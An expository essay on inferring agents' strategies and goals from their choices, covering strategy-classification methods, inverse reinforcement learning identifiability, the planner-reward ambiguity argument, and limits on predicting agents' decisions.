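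The optimal strategy also has this form. For example, if the sums are uniform between 0 and 100, a player with one box left should stop if the latest sum is the best so far and at least 50. With two boxes left, the threshold is about 69. After only a few games, the players' estimated thresholds were close to the optimal ones. A player who knows the distribution faces a different and easier problem, so this result is consistent with the earlier ones, but an observer can't reuse the list of candidate strategies from one version in the other. None of the three rules for ranks uses the amount of money in a box, so a list containing only those rules would have missed these players' strategy.

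### Sorting people by strategy

Much of the research on direct comparison concerns choices between two options. Suppose someone has to use three clues to judge which of two flats will be quieter. When the clues distinguish the flats, they are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. A person who uses *take-the-best* looks only at the most reliable clue on which the flats differ. Someone who uses the *weighted-additive* strategy adds up the reliabilities of the clues favouring each flat, and someone who uses *tallying* just counts those clues.

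If the first clue favours flat X and the other two favour flat Y, take-the-best picks X. The weighted-additive strategy picks Y, by 1.3 to 0.8, and so does tallying, by two to one. If the third clue instead favours neither flat, take-the-best and the weighted-additive strategy both pick X, while tallying ends in a tie. An experimenter needs both kinds of flat pairs to tell the three strategies apart.

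In 2003 the psychologists Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer used such comparisons to classify individual people. For each person, they computed how probable the choices were under every strategy on the list, with one error rate for all kinds of pairs, and picked the strategy that made the choices most probable. The error rate can be fitted to the choices instead of assumed. For example, if a person sees twenty pairs of the first kind and picks X in 17 of them, she made three mistakes under take-the-best, so the best-fitting error rate is 15%. Under tallying she made 17 mistakes, but an error rate above 50% would turn the strategy into its opposite, so the best permitted rate is 50%. The choices are then about 220 times more probable under take-the-best than under tallying.

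This procedure assumes that the person sticks to one strategy and makes mistakes equally often on every kind of pair. Benjamin Hilbig and Morten Moshagen later dropped the assumption of equal error rates, so their method allows for strategies that are harder to carry out on some pairs than on others. In 2019, Michael Lee, Kevin Gluck and Matthew Walsh dropped the assumption of a single strategy. They inferred when and how often each person changed strategy, using that person's choices, information searches and own accounts of how they had decided.

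### Following a strategy from trial to trial

A much simpler way of detecting changes is to keep a running score for each strategy. Maggi, Hock and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking subjects' strategies in behavioural choice experiments at trial resolution*, do this for animals and people who choose repeatedly between a few options. After each choice, the observer notes whether it was consistent with the strategy, and updates two totals:

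successes = 0.9 × successes + 1 if the choice was consistent,

failures = 0.9 × failures + 1 if it wasn't.

The factor of 0.9 makes old choices count for less. The prior for how likely the subject is to act in line with the strategy is a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over unknown probabilities. Adding the totals of successes and failures to its two parameters gives the posterior. If the prior is uniform, the posterior peaks at successes / (successes + failures).

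Suppose a rat has turned right for a long time and now starts turning left. If each trial's weight is multiplied by 0.9 with every new trial, the weighted count of successes for "go right" will have levelled off at 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10. After n left turns, the estimate for "go right" is 0.9ⁿ, so "go left" overtakes it on the seventh. Without the decay, a rat that had turned right a hundred times would have to turn left more than a hundred times before "go left" overtook "go right". However, the decay also limits the observer to ten trials' worth of evidence, which leaves the observer rather uncertain even about a rat that never varies.

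In one example, a rat in a Y-shaped maze got a reward for going right, then for going to the lit arm, then for going left, then for avoiding the light. The rule changed whenever the rat chose correctly ten times in a row or eleven times out of twelve. After the first change, around trial 25, "go right" remained the most probable strategy for over a hundred trials. The rat switched to following the light only in a session that began at trial 152.

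Maggi and colleagues also track strategies that depend on past choices and their outcomes. Under *win-stay*, the subject repeats a choice that has just brought a reward, and under *lose-shift* it abandons one that hasn't. Researchers often treat these as two halves of one strategy, but Maggi and colleagues found that rats, monkeys and humans used them independently, and that lose-shift was strong evidence that a subject had noticed the important features of a new rule before its performance reflected this.

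Each strategy has its own estimate, and the estimates don't have to add up to 1. When the light is on the left and the rat goes left, the estimates for "go left" and "go to the light" both rise. A rat that chooses at random will be consistent with each rule half the time. The observer can therefore take a high estimate to mean that the rat acts as if it followed the rule, but not that it does follow it. The method was accurate when Maggi and colleagues tested it on a simulated agent that switched between known strategies every hundred trials.

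### Looking at more than the choices

An employer with ℓ = 1 and one with a cutoff of 2 always hire the same applicant, so we can't tell them apart from their hiring decisions. But they need different information. The employer with the cutoff has to know how many applicants she has seen, while the other only has to remember whether a candidate has already appeared.

An experimenter can use this difference by hiding the number of applicants so far behind a box on the screen, which the employer may click to open. Suppose, for illustration, that someone with a cutoff opens the box in 80% of interviews and someone who counts candidates opens it in 20%. If the employer opens it in each of three interviews, the odds that she uses a cutoff rather than counting rise by a factor of (0.8/0.2)³ = 64, assuming that each click is independent of the others given the rule. A few observations of what she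 looks at could therefore show which rule she uses, even though no number of hiring decisions can.

Psychologists have used screens of this kind for decades to study choices like the one between flats. Someone using take-the-best should compare both flats on the first clue before opening anything else, while someone using the weighted-additive strategy should open all the clues for one flat and then all those for the other. Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 2008 that people whose choices fitted one of these strategies searched differently from people whose choices fitted the other. The experimenters had sorted people by their choices alone, so the search data provided an independent check.

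Decision times can also help. Take-the-best needs more steps when the flats agree on the first clues, so a person who uses it should take longer over such pairs. Andreas Glöckner's 2009 method multiplies the probabilities of choices, decision times and confidence ratings under each strategy, just as the observer multiplied the probabilities of hiring decisions. But each new kind of data requires its own assumptions, because a person may open a box out of curiosity or take a long time because the phone rang.

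### When the true strategy isn't on the list

Bayes' rule divides the probability among the listed strategies, so one of them can look almost certain even if all of them are wrong. Suppose the observer still considers only h = 3 and ℓ = 2, with an error rate of 0.1, but the employer actually has a cutoff of 5 and never makes a mistake. Half of her searches don't separate the two rules, because the second applicant is a candidate. In the other half, if a candidate appears at position 3 or 4, she rejects it, and the odds move by a factor of 9 towards ℓ = 2. If none does, she hires the next candidate, and the odds move by the same factor towards h = 3.

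The two cases are equally likely, so when there are many applicants the evidence goes up and down like a series of coin tosses. After a hundred informative searches, one rule could easily be ahead by ten. The odds in its favour would then be 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to 1. A second observer who watched a different set of her searches could be just as certain of the other rule.

The observer can catch this by checking how well the winning rule fits, as well as whether it beats its rival. Each of the two rules gets about 19% of this employer's choices wrong, but the observer had assumed an error rate of 10%. The running scores of Maggi and colleagues include such a check, because the estimates can rise only so far when the true strategy is not among those tested. If a rat alternates between the arms and the observer tracks only "go left" and "go right", both estimates stay around one half,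 which should make him suspect that the true strategy is missing. But if he fits the employer's error rate to the data instead of assuming it, he may miss the problem and conclude that the employer follows one of the two rules and is careless about a fifth of the time.

Economists have run into this problem with real data. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Within a round, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette (2011) compared a list of strategies and found that two accounted for more than 80% of the strategies people played: always defecting, and *tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Yves Breitmoser later pointed out that *semi-grim*, a strategy missing from their list,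 fitted the data better. In one version of semi-grim, a player cooperates with probability 0.4 after any round in which one player cooperated and the other defected. The comparison couldn't find this strategy, even though it is no more complicated than tit-for-tat.

One remedy is to put every possible strategy on the list. *Non-parametric Bayesian inference of strategies in repeated games* (Kleiman-Weiner, Tenenbaum and Zhou, 2018) represents a strategy as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a limited number of states. Each state determines a move, perhaps with some randomness, and the other player's move determines the next state or its probability. Tit-for-tat and semi-grim need two states, and always defecting needs one.

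There are infinitely many automata, so the prior has to favour some over others. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues build their prior by a process like breaking up a stick of length 1. The first state gets a random part of the stick, the second gets a random part of what remains, and so on. With one natural setting, the pieces are on average 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in length. The automaton tends to enter states with long pieces from every other state. Automata that keep returning to a few states are therefore more probable, but none has probability zero. A sampling algorithm then searches for automata that fit the observed moves, allowing for errors. In simulations, it found the true strategy quickly from limited data. It also found strategies of varying complexity in records of human play, although the true strategies there are unknown.

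Correa, Griffiths and Daw (2024), in *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning*, use short computer programs instead of automata. One part of each program updates a small memory after each outcome, and another chooses the next action. The programs combine pieces such as numbers, comparisons and if-statements, and shorter programs have a higher prior probability. For repeated choices between two slot machines with unknown odds, the search found win-stay, lose-shift, as well as more effective programs that add up the evidence for each machine. One of these counts wins and ignores losses, which resembles how rodents learn in some experiments.

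However, Correa and colleagues don't fit the programs to anyone's choices. They score each program by how much reward it earns and how simple it is, so the search finds strategies that an agent would have good reason to use. An observer could add these to his list, or he could replace the reward in the score with the probability that the program assigns to the choices he has seen. Agents might still use strategies that are neither short nor effective.

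An open-ended list also requires assumptions, because which strategies count as simple depends on the language used to describe them. An automaton that sees only whether each applicant is a candidate needs three states for ℓ = 2, but 37 states for a cutoff of 37, since it has to count the applicants. In Correa and colleagues' language, each whole number is half as probable as the one before, so the number 37 is about 34 billion times less probable than the number 2. (A program could produce 37 with a higher probability by computing 6 × 6 + 1.) Both priors would make the observer slow to recognise the nearly optimal strategy for a hundred applicants. Enough data would overcome this, but an observer who has seen only a few searches might do better with a short list from someone who knows how people hire.

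Recent work also keeps to short lists of candidate strategies and tries to make the comparison more reliable. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, set out a procedure with separate models of the task, the agent's thinking, and the slips that occur between a decision and the action. Before applying it to people, they simulate data from each candidate model and check that the comparison picks the model that produced them. An observer of employers could do the same, and would discover before recruiting any subjects that his searches can't distinguish ℓ = 1 from h = 2.

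Ostwald and colleagues also describe a similar tie in learning. In a simple task with two slot machines, a person who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule makes the same decisions as one who moves an estimate part of the way towards each new outcome, provided the step size changes in the right way. For example, if she starts with a uniform prior over how often a machine pays out, then after n plays her Bayesian estimate moves by exactly 1/(n + 3) of the distance to the next outcome, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The two would be separate entries on many lists of strategies, but no record of choices could distinguish them.

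### Compared with sorting by rewards

Direct comparison needs far less data when the observer's list includes the agent's strategy. Qiao and Beling could have tried it on their simulated employers, whose rules they knew. If the cutoffs were 6, 15 and 45, a single search would separate the first two whenever a candidate appeared at any position from 6 to 14, which happens 64% of the time. For cutoffs of 15 and 45, the figure is 68%. After five searches by an employer who makes no mistakes, the chance that no such candidate has appeared is below 1% in each case. The recovered rewards took around seventy searches to separate the groups that well. The comparison is a little unfair, because the observer knows the three cutoffs in advance and k-means doesn't, and because the simulated employers' cutoffs varied slightly within each group. But the gap is large, and it suggests that inferring rewards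 is an inefficient way to recognise a strategy the observer could have listed beforehand.

Direct comparison also needs less knowledge of the environment. The observer doesn't have to know the transition probabilities, choose a discount factor or compute an optimal policy, because each strategy gives the probability of a choice directly from what the agent has seen. The strategies can use the whole history, so the observer doesn't lose information by pooling state-action counts. But he does need to know enough about the agents to list candidate strategies. A regulator who sees an unfamiliar trading program on the market can recover a reward vector from its orders the same day, but may have no idea which strategies to compare.

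In such a case the regulator can use the two approaches in sequence. He could cluster the accounts by their inferred rewards, study a few accounts from each cluster until he can write down a rule for them, and then test that rule on new orders from the other accounts in the cluster. If the rule predicts those orders well, that is some evidence that the accounts share a strategy. Such a test would have helped with the studies of traders and shoppers.

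A posterior probability of 0.99 for ℓ = 2 is a definite claim about how the employer decides, though only in comparison with the other rules on the list, whereas a reward vector tells the observer something about strategies only when he compares it with the vectors of other agents. However, a rule may not tell him what the employer will do in a new situation. Suppose he is sure that she uses a cutoff of 3 when there are four applicants. If a hundred people apply next time, she might hire the first candidate from position 3 onwards, or she might again let half of the applicants go by and start at position 51. Both are natural continuations of the same rule. To choose between them without watching her again, he would have to know what she is trying to achieve and how she arrived at her cutoff.

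## What do the recovered rewards say about the agent's goals?

A recovered reward can be used as a *signature*, a set of numbers used to group agents who choose alike, or as a description of what an agent wants. Qiao and Beling need only a signature, but anyone who hopes to help an agent or explain its behaviour needs the description. Rewards that sort agents well do not necessarily describe what those agents want.

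In the secretary experiments, the recovered rewards helped distinguish the agents' decision rules but did not correctly represent their goals. All the simulated employers faced the same problem, so if they had a goal, it was to hire the best applicant. Rewards that correctly represented this goal would have been the same for every employer, and k-means could not have used them to tell the employers apart. The recovered rewards separated the employers who count non-candidates, with a score of 0.986, because the rewards implied different goals for agents who differed only in their rules.

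A signature can also be good enough for sorting agents when the rewards in it are wrong about their goals, if the error is the same for every agent. If we multiply every recovered reward by −1, an agent that seemed to love a place now seems to hate it, but the distances between agents stay the same. K-means finds the same clusters and the NMI score doesn't change, so the observer can't use any clustering score to check whether the signs are right.

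### An agent that picks A 73% of the time

An agent chooses between options A and B again and again, and takes A 73% of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of A is 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the value of A minus the value of B. This equals 73% whenever β times the gap is 1, and many pairs of numbers meet that condition:

| β | Value of A minus value of B | What the agent would be like |
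|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | mildly prefers A and takes some care |
| 0.1 | 10 | strongly prefers A but is careless |
| −1 | −1 | prefers B and usually picks the worse option |

More data would measure the 73% more precisely without favouring any row. Gaps of 1 and 10 differ only in scale, though the difference would matter to someone deciding how much to spend on getting the agent its A. The gap of −1 reverses the preference and requires a negative β. A person who has mixed up two buttons would behave this way. Observers exclude the possibility by assuming that β is positive, usually without comment. This assumption is sensible for most agents, but the choices themselves provide no evidence for it.

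### The argument from planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this example into a general argument. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy p(R).

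Suppose he knows that policy perfectly. He can then predict everything the agent will do, so watching it any longer would teach him nothing. He still has to divide the policy into a planner and a reward, and for every possible reward function there is a planner that fits. (The proof is one line long: take the planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward it receives.) Here are five ways to divide the policy of an employer who uses a cutoff of 3 for four applicants, when the best cutoff is 2:

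| What she wants | How she gets from there to her choices |
|---|---|
| to hire the best applicant | plans fairly well but waits too long |
| nothing in particular | follows a fixed rule regardless of what she wants |
| to do exactly what she does | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| to do anything except what she does | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| to avoid hiring the best applicant | plans as in the top row, but for the opposite of what she wants |

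This ambiguity is worse than those from shifting, scaling or shaping a reward, because the rows describe incompatible desires. Observing her in more environments doesn't remove it, since each planner also determines what she does there. Someone who acts on her behalf could therefore serve her very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy he follows, she might have a reward function for which he loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

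Most of the rows look contrived, but a preference for simplicity, which scientists use to choose among theories that fit the same data, would not remove them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that describes an object. Any program that describes a planner and a reward also yields the policy, because one can run the planner on the reward, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra lines also turn a program for the policy into one of the contrived pairs. For example, the reward can give 1 to the action the policy takes and 0 to the others, and the planner can take the action with the highest immediate reward. The contrived pairs are therefore always close to the simplest possible. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a few lines, so the intended pair and its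 mirror image are about equally simple.

They also argue that the intended pair is much more complex than the contrived ones, though they call this a conjecture. If they are right, a preference for simplicity would mislead the observer. A sensible account of someone's biases has to include many numbers, such as how much an irrelevant figure changes the price she would pay for chocolate, and how much it changes the price she would pay for wine. People's judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and a person may change her mind when someone argues with her. An account of her biases therefore contains information that her behaviour alone doesn't provide.

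The proven part of the argument depends on what counts as "a few lines". Armstrong and Mindermann require only that the difference in description length stays below some constant that seems small, but under a simplicity prior every extra bit halves the probability, so a pair that takes 20 more bits to describe is about a million times less probable. A programming language that makes "the opposite of" awkward to express could therefore make one of two mirror-image pairs much more probable than the other. This weakens the claim that the pairs are equally probable, but it doesn't make simplicity a guide to what the agent wants, because the observer chose the language and nothing the agent does could show him that he chose the wrong one.

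They think the observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs he can't learn from behaviour alone about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

### Assuming or learning how the agent plans

An observer who assumes only that the agent is reasonably competent should prefer two of the contrived pairs to the explanation that the employer wants the best applicant and waits too long. The assumption does rule out an employer who wants to avoid the best applicant, because her choices would serve that goal terribly. But an employer who wants to do exactly what she does never makes a mistake, and neither does one who wants nothing in particular, because every choice is equally good for her. The employer who wants the best applicant and waits too long does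 make mistakes.

He can avoid this by restricting the rewards as well, for example by allowing them to depend only on the rank of the person she hires. This rules out the possibility that she wants to do exactly what she does, but not that she is indifferent, so he must also assume that she cares whom she hires. The three assumptions rule out all the contrived rows of the table. But he can no longer discover that she enjoys interviewing or hates rejecting people, because his assumptions exclude those wishes.

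An observer can also try to learn the agent's planner from tasks where it already knows what the agent wants. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated agents on small grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. Some agents planned optimally. Others discounted the future hyperbolically, looked only a short way ahead, or misjudged how likely their moves were to fail. There were six types of agent, and a noisy version of each brought the total to twelve.

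A neural network took a grid and a reward function as inputs and returned a policy. Shah and colleagues first trained it on 7,000 grids with known rewards until it imitated the agent's way of planning. They then froze the network and, on 1,000 other grids, searched for the rewards that made it reproduce what the agent did. To score an inferred reward, they planned optimally for it and measured how much of the greatest possible true reward this earned:

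| How the observer models the agent's planning | Average over the twelve agents |
|---|---|
| learns it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| starts from an optimal planner and adjusts it, with no known rewards | 86.4% |
| assumes Boltzmann choice | 79.7% |
| assumes optimal choice | 67.0% |

Learning the planner therefore helps when the alternative is a fixed assumption that is often wrong. But the network is only an approximate planner, which reduces performance. When the agent really was optimal, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, while the network that had learned from known rewards scored 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximation hurt performance more than the learning helped.

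They also tried learning the planner and the rewards together from a random start, with no known rewards and no assumption of competence. This is the situation Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and the result supports their argument. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, this version predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's moves, more than any other method, but its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of what was possible. An observer who chose a method by its predictions would therefore have chosen the one whose rewards were worthless. The inferred rewards earned the same 2.6% for all twelve agents, which suggests that they hardly depended on which agent the observer had watched.

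The rewards treated as known may also be wrong. An experimenter can pay participants only if they hire the best applicant, but some may also want to finish the session quickly. Treating payment as their only goal would mistake this impatience for a planning bias. Shah and colleagues' method also assumes that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks. They call this a strong assumption because people may have special habits for particular tasks.

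*Human irrationality* showed in simulations that an agent's mistakes can even help an observer infer its rewards, if the observer has the right model of how the agent plans. For example, a rational agent would keep away from two rewards beside a hole, but an optimist may risk approaching the larger one and so reveal which one is larger.

Looking inside the agent can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls his bet. Her call would make sense if she wanted his money and judged from the cards that she would probably win, but also if she wanted to flatter him by losing and judged from his manner that he would probably win. If we could read the procedure in her head and found that it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they exceed one half, we would conclude that she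 wants the money. This works only if we know what the parts of the procedure stand for, and nobody has labelled them in a human brain.

### Watching the agent in several environments

Even if we assume the observer knows how the agent plans, several rewards may fit the agent's choices equally well, and new environments help to distinguish them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two sources of this ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity comes from shifting and scaling the reward, and is harmless because it concerns only the units. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because one environment doesn't test everything. For example, suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x, which passes through square y. The agent might care only about x, or it might like y as well. If the observer builds a wall that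 makes x eleven steps away and y only four, and the agent now stops at y, the observer learns that y is worth something and roughly how much compared with x.

If the agent is always optimal and the observer can choose the transition probabilities freely, a few experiments are enough to find the agent's best and worst states. The observer first arranges the states in pairs. In each state, the agent can either stay forever or move to the other state in the pair, so its choice shows which of the two it prefers. One experiment can test all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. With 100 states, the observer can find the best state in seven rounds and the worst in seven more.

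In each remaining state s, he then lets the agent choose between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the worst state counts as 0 and the best as 1, leaving shows that s is worth at most 1 − α, and staying shows that it is worth at least that much. By changing α, he halves the range of possible values in each round. Seven rounds narrow the range to less than 0.01 for all the states at once, which makes 21 experiments in total.

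Few observers have such control, but even just moving a maze's walls can resolve ambiguities that remain when the agent is observed in a single maze. Amin and Singh simulated agents on a 10 × 10 grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth 0. With a single maze, even the best of the many settings they tried gave an error of more than 5 on at least one square.

Noisy agents offer more information, because the frequency of a choice shows how strong the preference is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, determine exactly how much. Their agent chooses by the Boltzmann rule and allows for its own future noise when it plans. If the observer knows β and every choice probability π(a | s), the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

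R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. With n states there are n free numbers, however long he watches. For the 500 unknown rewards on Qiao and Beling's grid of 100 squares, that leaves 100 free numbers.

The free numbers represent how much the agent values being in each state later on. A single environment mixes these future values with the immediate rewards, and a second one can separate them. Take an agent in the two-state world that moves to B 73% of the time from either state, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Both of these reward functions fit:

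| Move | Likes going to B | Likes being in B |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | −8 |
| B to A | 0 | 10 |
| B to B | 1 | 2 |

In the right-hand column, choosing B as the next state lowers the immediate reward by 8, but every move that starts in B earns 10 more than the same move from A. At a discount factor of 0.9, that future gain is worth 9, so the net advantage of moving to B is 1, the same as in the left-hand column. If the discount factor drops to 0.5, the gain is worth only 5 and the net advantage becomes −3. An agent that likes being in B would then go there 5% of the time, while one that likes going there would still do so 73% of the time. An experimenter could lower the discount factor by making the task more likely to end after each move.

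Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the environments differ in the right way. In practice, the difference must also be large enough to detect. If the discount factor changed only from 0.9 to 0.89, the agent that likes being in B would go there 71% of the time instead of 73%, and the observer would need thousands of choices to notice.

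None of this answers Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which holds even if the observer can watch the agent in any environment. An agent that reliably acts against its own reward behaves like a competent agent with the opposite reward, in every maze and at every discount factor. Amin and Singh assume that the agent is optimal, and Cao and colleagues assume a known, positive β. Their experiments show what the agent wants if those assumptions are true. The experiments also can't rule out that the agent wants nothing at all, and Amin and Singh don't require their algorithm to recognise such an agent.

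### What a wrong model of the agent does to its reward

A slightly wrong model of how an agent plans sometimes leads to only a slightly wrong inferred reward, but small errors can also compound. Suppose an optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses between a reward of 1 that is one move away and a reward of 2 that is eleven moves away. The ten extra moves reduce the far reward's relative value to 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70, so the agent takes the near one. An observer who thinks the discount factor is 0.95 will calculate that the far reward must be less than 1/0.95¹⁰ = 1.67. This rules out the true value of 2, and seeing the agent repeat the choice would only make the observer more confident.

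The same can happen when the observer knows the discount factor but overlooks a limit on the agent's thinking. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, describe a captain who can sail to port A, B or C, worth 10, 5 and 1 to him. The best route to A passes through shark-infested waters, where a wrong turn carries a penalty of 100. He is tired and knows that he makes mistakes, so he takes a safer route to B. If he never made mistakes, the route to A would be his only optimal choice. An observer who assumes he never does must therefore reject the true rewards, even with exact knowledge of his policy. Çelikok and colleagues define a larger set of rewards that includes the true ones, but to use it the observer has to know what kind of limit the captain is under.

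The damage depends on the task as well as the bias. When Shah and colleagues' network assumed optimal planning but the agent was noisy, the inferred rewards earned 8.5% of the maximum, compared with 90.7% when it assumed noise. Assuming optimal planning did little harm when the agents were biased but not noisy. Their scores ranged from 83% to 88%, compared with 87% for the truly optimal agent. Shah and colleagues think this is because the biased agents still ended up on the best square, and knowing that square was enough to do well. The same assumption could do far more harm in a task where the bias changed the destination, as it does for the captain.

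Errors in the assumed decision model matter much less to an observer who only wants to sort agents. If he uses a discount factor of 0.95 for everyone, he can still separate agents who take the near reward from those who take the far one. Sorting becomes unreliable when the error affects some agents more than others, for instance if half of the captains are tired and he wants to group them by the port they prefer.

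### Predicting what the agent will do next

Predicting an agent's actions requires more than a signature, but it doesn't require knowing the agent's true goals. An observer who gets the signs of both the planner and the reward wrong will still predict every action correctly in every environment. This ambiguity matters only if the observer wants to help the agent or judge it. Prediction becomes a problem when explanations that agree on past behaviour disagree about what the agent will do in the next situation.

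An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict its decisions, because he may not know what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study this problem for AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the system chooses what it expects to work best, and that its expectations are correct in the environment where it was observed. They then ask which of its decisions the observer can predict after the environment changes.

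In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and 40% of the patients have a certain blood pressure. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half of the time. A new drug now gives everybody that blood pressure. An observer can't predict which treatment the system will choose, because nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to either treatment once their blood pressure changed. Treatment 1 might work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere between 20% and 80%. The ranges overlap, and Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that agree with everything the observer has seen. The system would choose treatment 1 under the first set, which gives success rates of 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0, but it would choose treatment 0 under the second, where the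 rates are 40% and 80%.

If the system has no further information about the patient, their theorem lets an observer rule out a decision exactly when the worst case for some alternative is better than the best case for that decision. Suppose a share q of the patients had the relevant blood pressure from the start. Treatment 1 would then work for at least q of all patients, and treatment 0 for at most 1 − q/2, so the observer could be sure that the system would choose treatment 1 if q exceeded two thirds. Predictions are more secure when the new situation was already common in the old environment.

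This limits the best argument for inferring rewards, which was that they let an observer predict what the commuter will do when the city removes the barrier. He can predict this only if he also knows how she expects the bridge to work afterwards. If she expects the traffic to get worse, she may stay on the ring road even if he has inferred her rewards exactly.

Rewards are also harder to infer when agents respond to one another, as with the blue soldiers, who might value distance from the enemy or only survival. Suppose a ranger patrols the north of a park on half of the days and the south on the others, and a poacher goes north 73% of the time. He may get 1 more unit of reward from hunting in the north and not care about rangers. Or he may have the same preference for the north but lose 8 units when he is in the same place as the ranger. With an even patrol, the average loss is the same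 in both places, so the two poachers behave identically. If the ranger now patrols only the north, the fearless poacher still goes there 73% of the time, but the cautious one does so less than 0.1% of the time.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* proves that this problem can persist with unlimited data. In some games, an observer who watches responses to one fixed policy can't guarantee a small loss when he later chooses his own policy. The remedy is to vary the policy on purpose. The paper's method keeps a running estimate of the other player's reward and picks policies whose responses will be informative about the parts that matter for the ranger's own choice, without trying to recover the whole reward. After K rounds, the loss from acting on the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method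 can improve on this rate in the hardest games.

Here too the guarantee depends on a model of the other player, which assumes that he responds to each policy by the Boltzmann rule with his true reward. A poacher who realised that the ranger was experimenting might hunt in the north for a few weeks to mislead him.

### What behaviour can rule out

An observer can also ask which explanations the choices exclude. De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, consider an observer who sees a single sequence of actions and knows what each outcome is worth to the agent, but not what the agent believed or what news it received along the way. The observer asks whether any combination of beliefs and news could have made the sequence optimal.

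Very odd sequences of choices can pass this test. A chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. If she completes both, the project returns 4 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones. She invests in the first round and then pulls out, so she loses 1 whatever the conditions, when she could have stayed out and lost nothing. Both decisions would have been sensible if she had good news before the first round and bad news after it, though critics may call her incompetent.

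Other sequences of choices can't be justified by any beliefs or news. Suppose a firm can bet on one of two technologies. The right bet is worth 5 and the wrong one 3, and waiting before betting multiplies the payoff by δ. If the firm waits, it can get at most 5δ. If it tossed a coin and bet immediately, its expected payoff would be 4, whichever technology was the right one. Nothing the firm believes or expects to learn can therefore justify waiting if δ is below 4/5. If δ is at least 4/5, waiting makes sense for a firm that thinks both technologies are equally likely to succeed and expects to find out soon which one will.

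de Oliveira and Lamba prove that the observer can always settle the matter with an argument of this kind. A sequence has no justification exactly when a single rule for deviating from it would have made the agent better off along that sequence, and no worse off elsewhere, whatever the true state of the world. The rule may use only the past. "Stay out if you are going to pull back later" isn't allowed, because the executive doesn't know that yet in the first round. "Stay out" is allowed, but it would also apply when she goes on to complete a good project, and would then cost her a gain of 2. This is why her behaviour survives and the impatient firm's doesn't.

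With many agents the test becomes stricter. Each executive who pulls back loses 1, and each who carries on gains at most 2. If more than two thirds pulled back, the executives as a group would lose money on average and would have done better to stay out. An observer who assumes the firms are rational can also use the test to learn about their preferences. For example, if 90% of firms wait, δ must be at least 0.95. This gives a range for δ rather than a single value, but it requires no assumption about what the firms knew.

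Such a test can only reject assumptions about goal, rationality and information together. If the observer knows nothing about an employer's information, no choice she makes can rule out that she wants only the best applicant. She might even hire a non-candidate halfway through because she has just learned that she already sent the best applicant away, so nobody she can still hire would serve her goal any better. In a laboratory, where the experimenter controls what she knows, a cutoff of 3 with four applicants does rule out an employer who wants only the best applicant and chooses optimally. But it doesn't show whether she is bad at the task or has another goal, such as enjoying the interviews.
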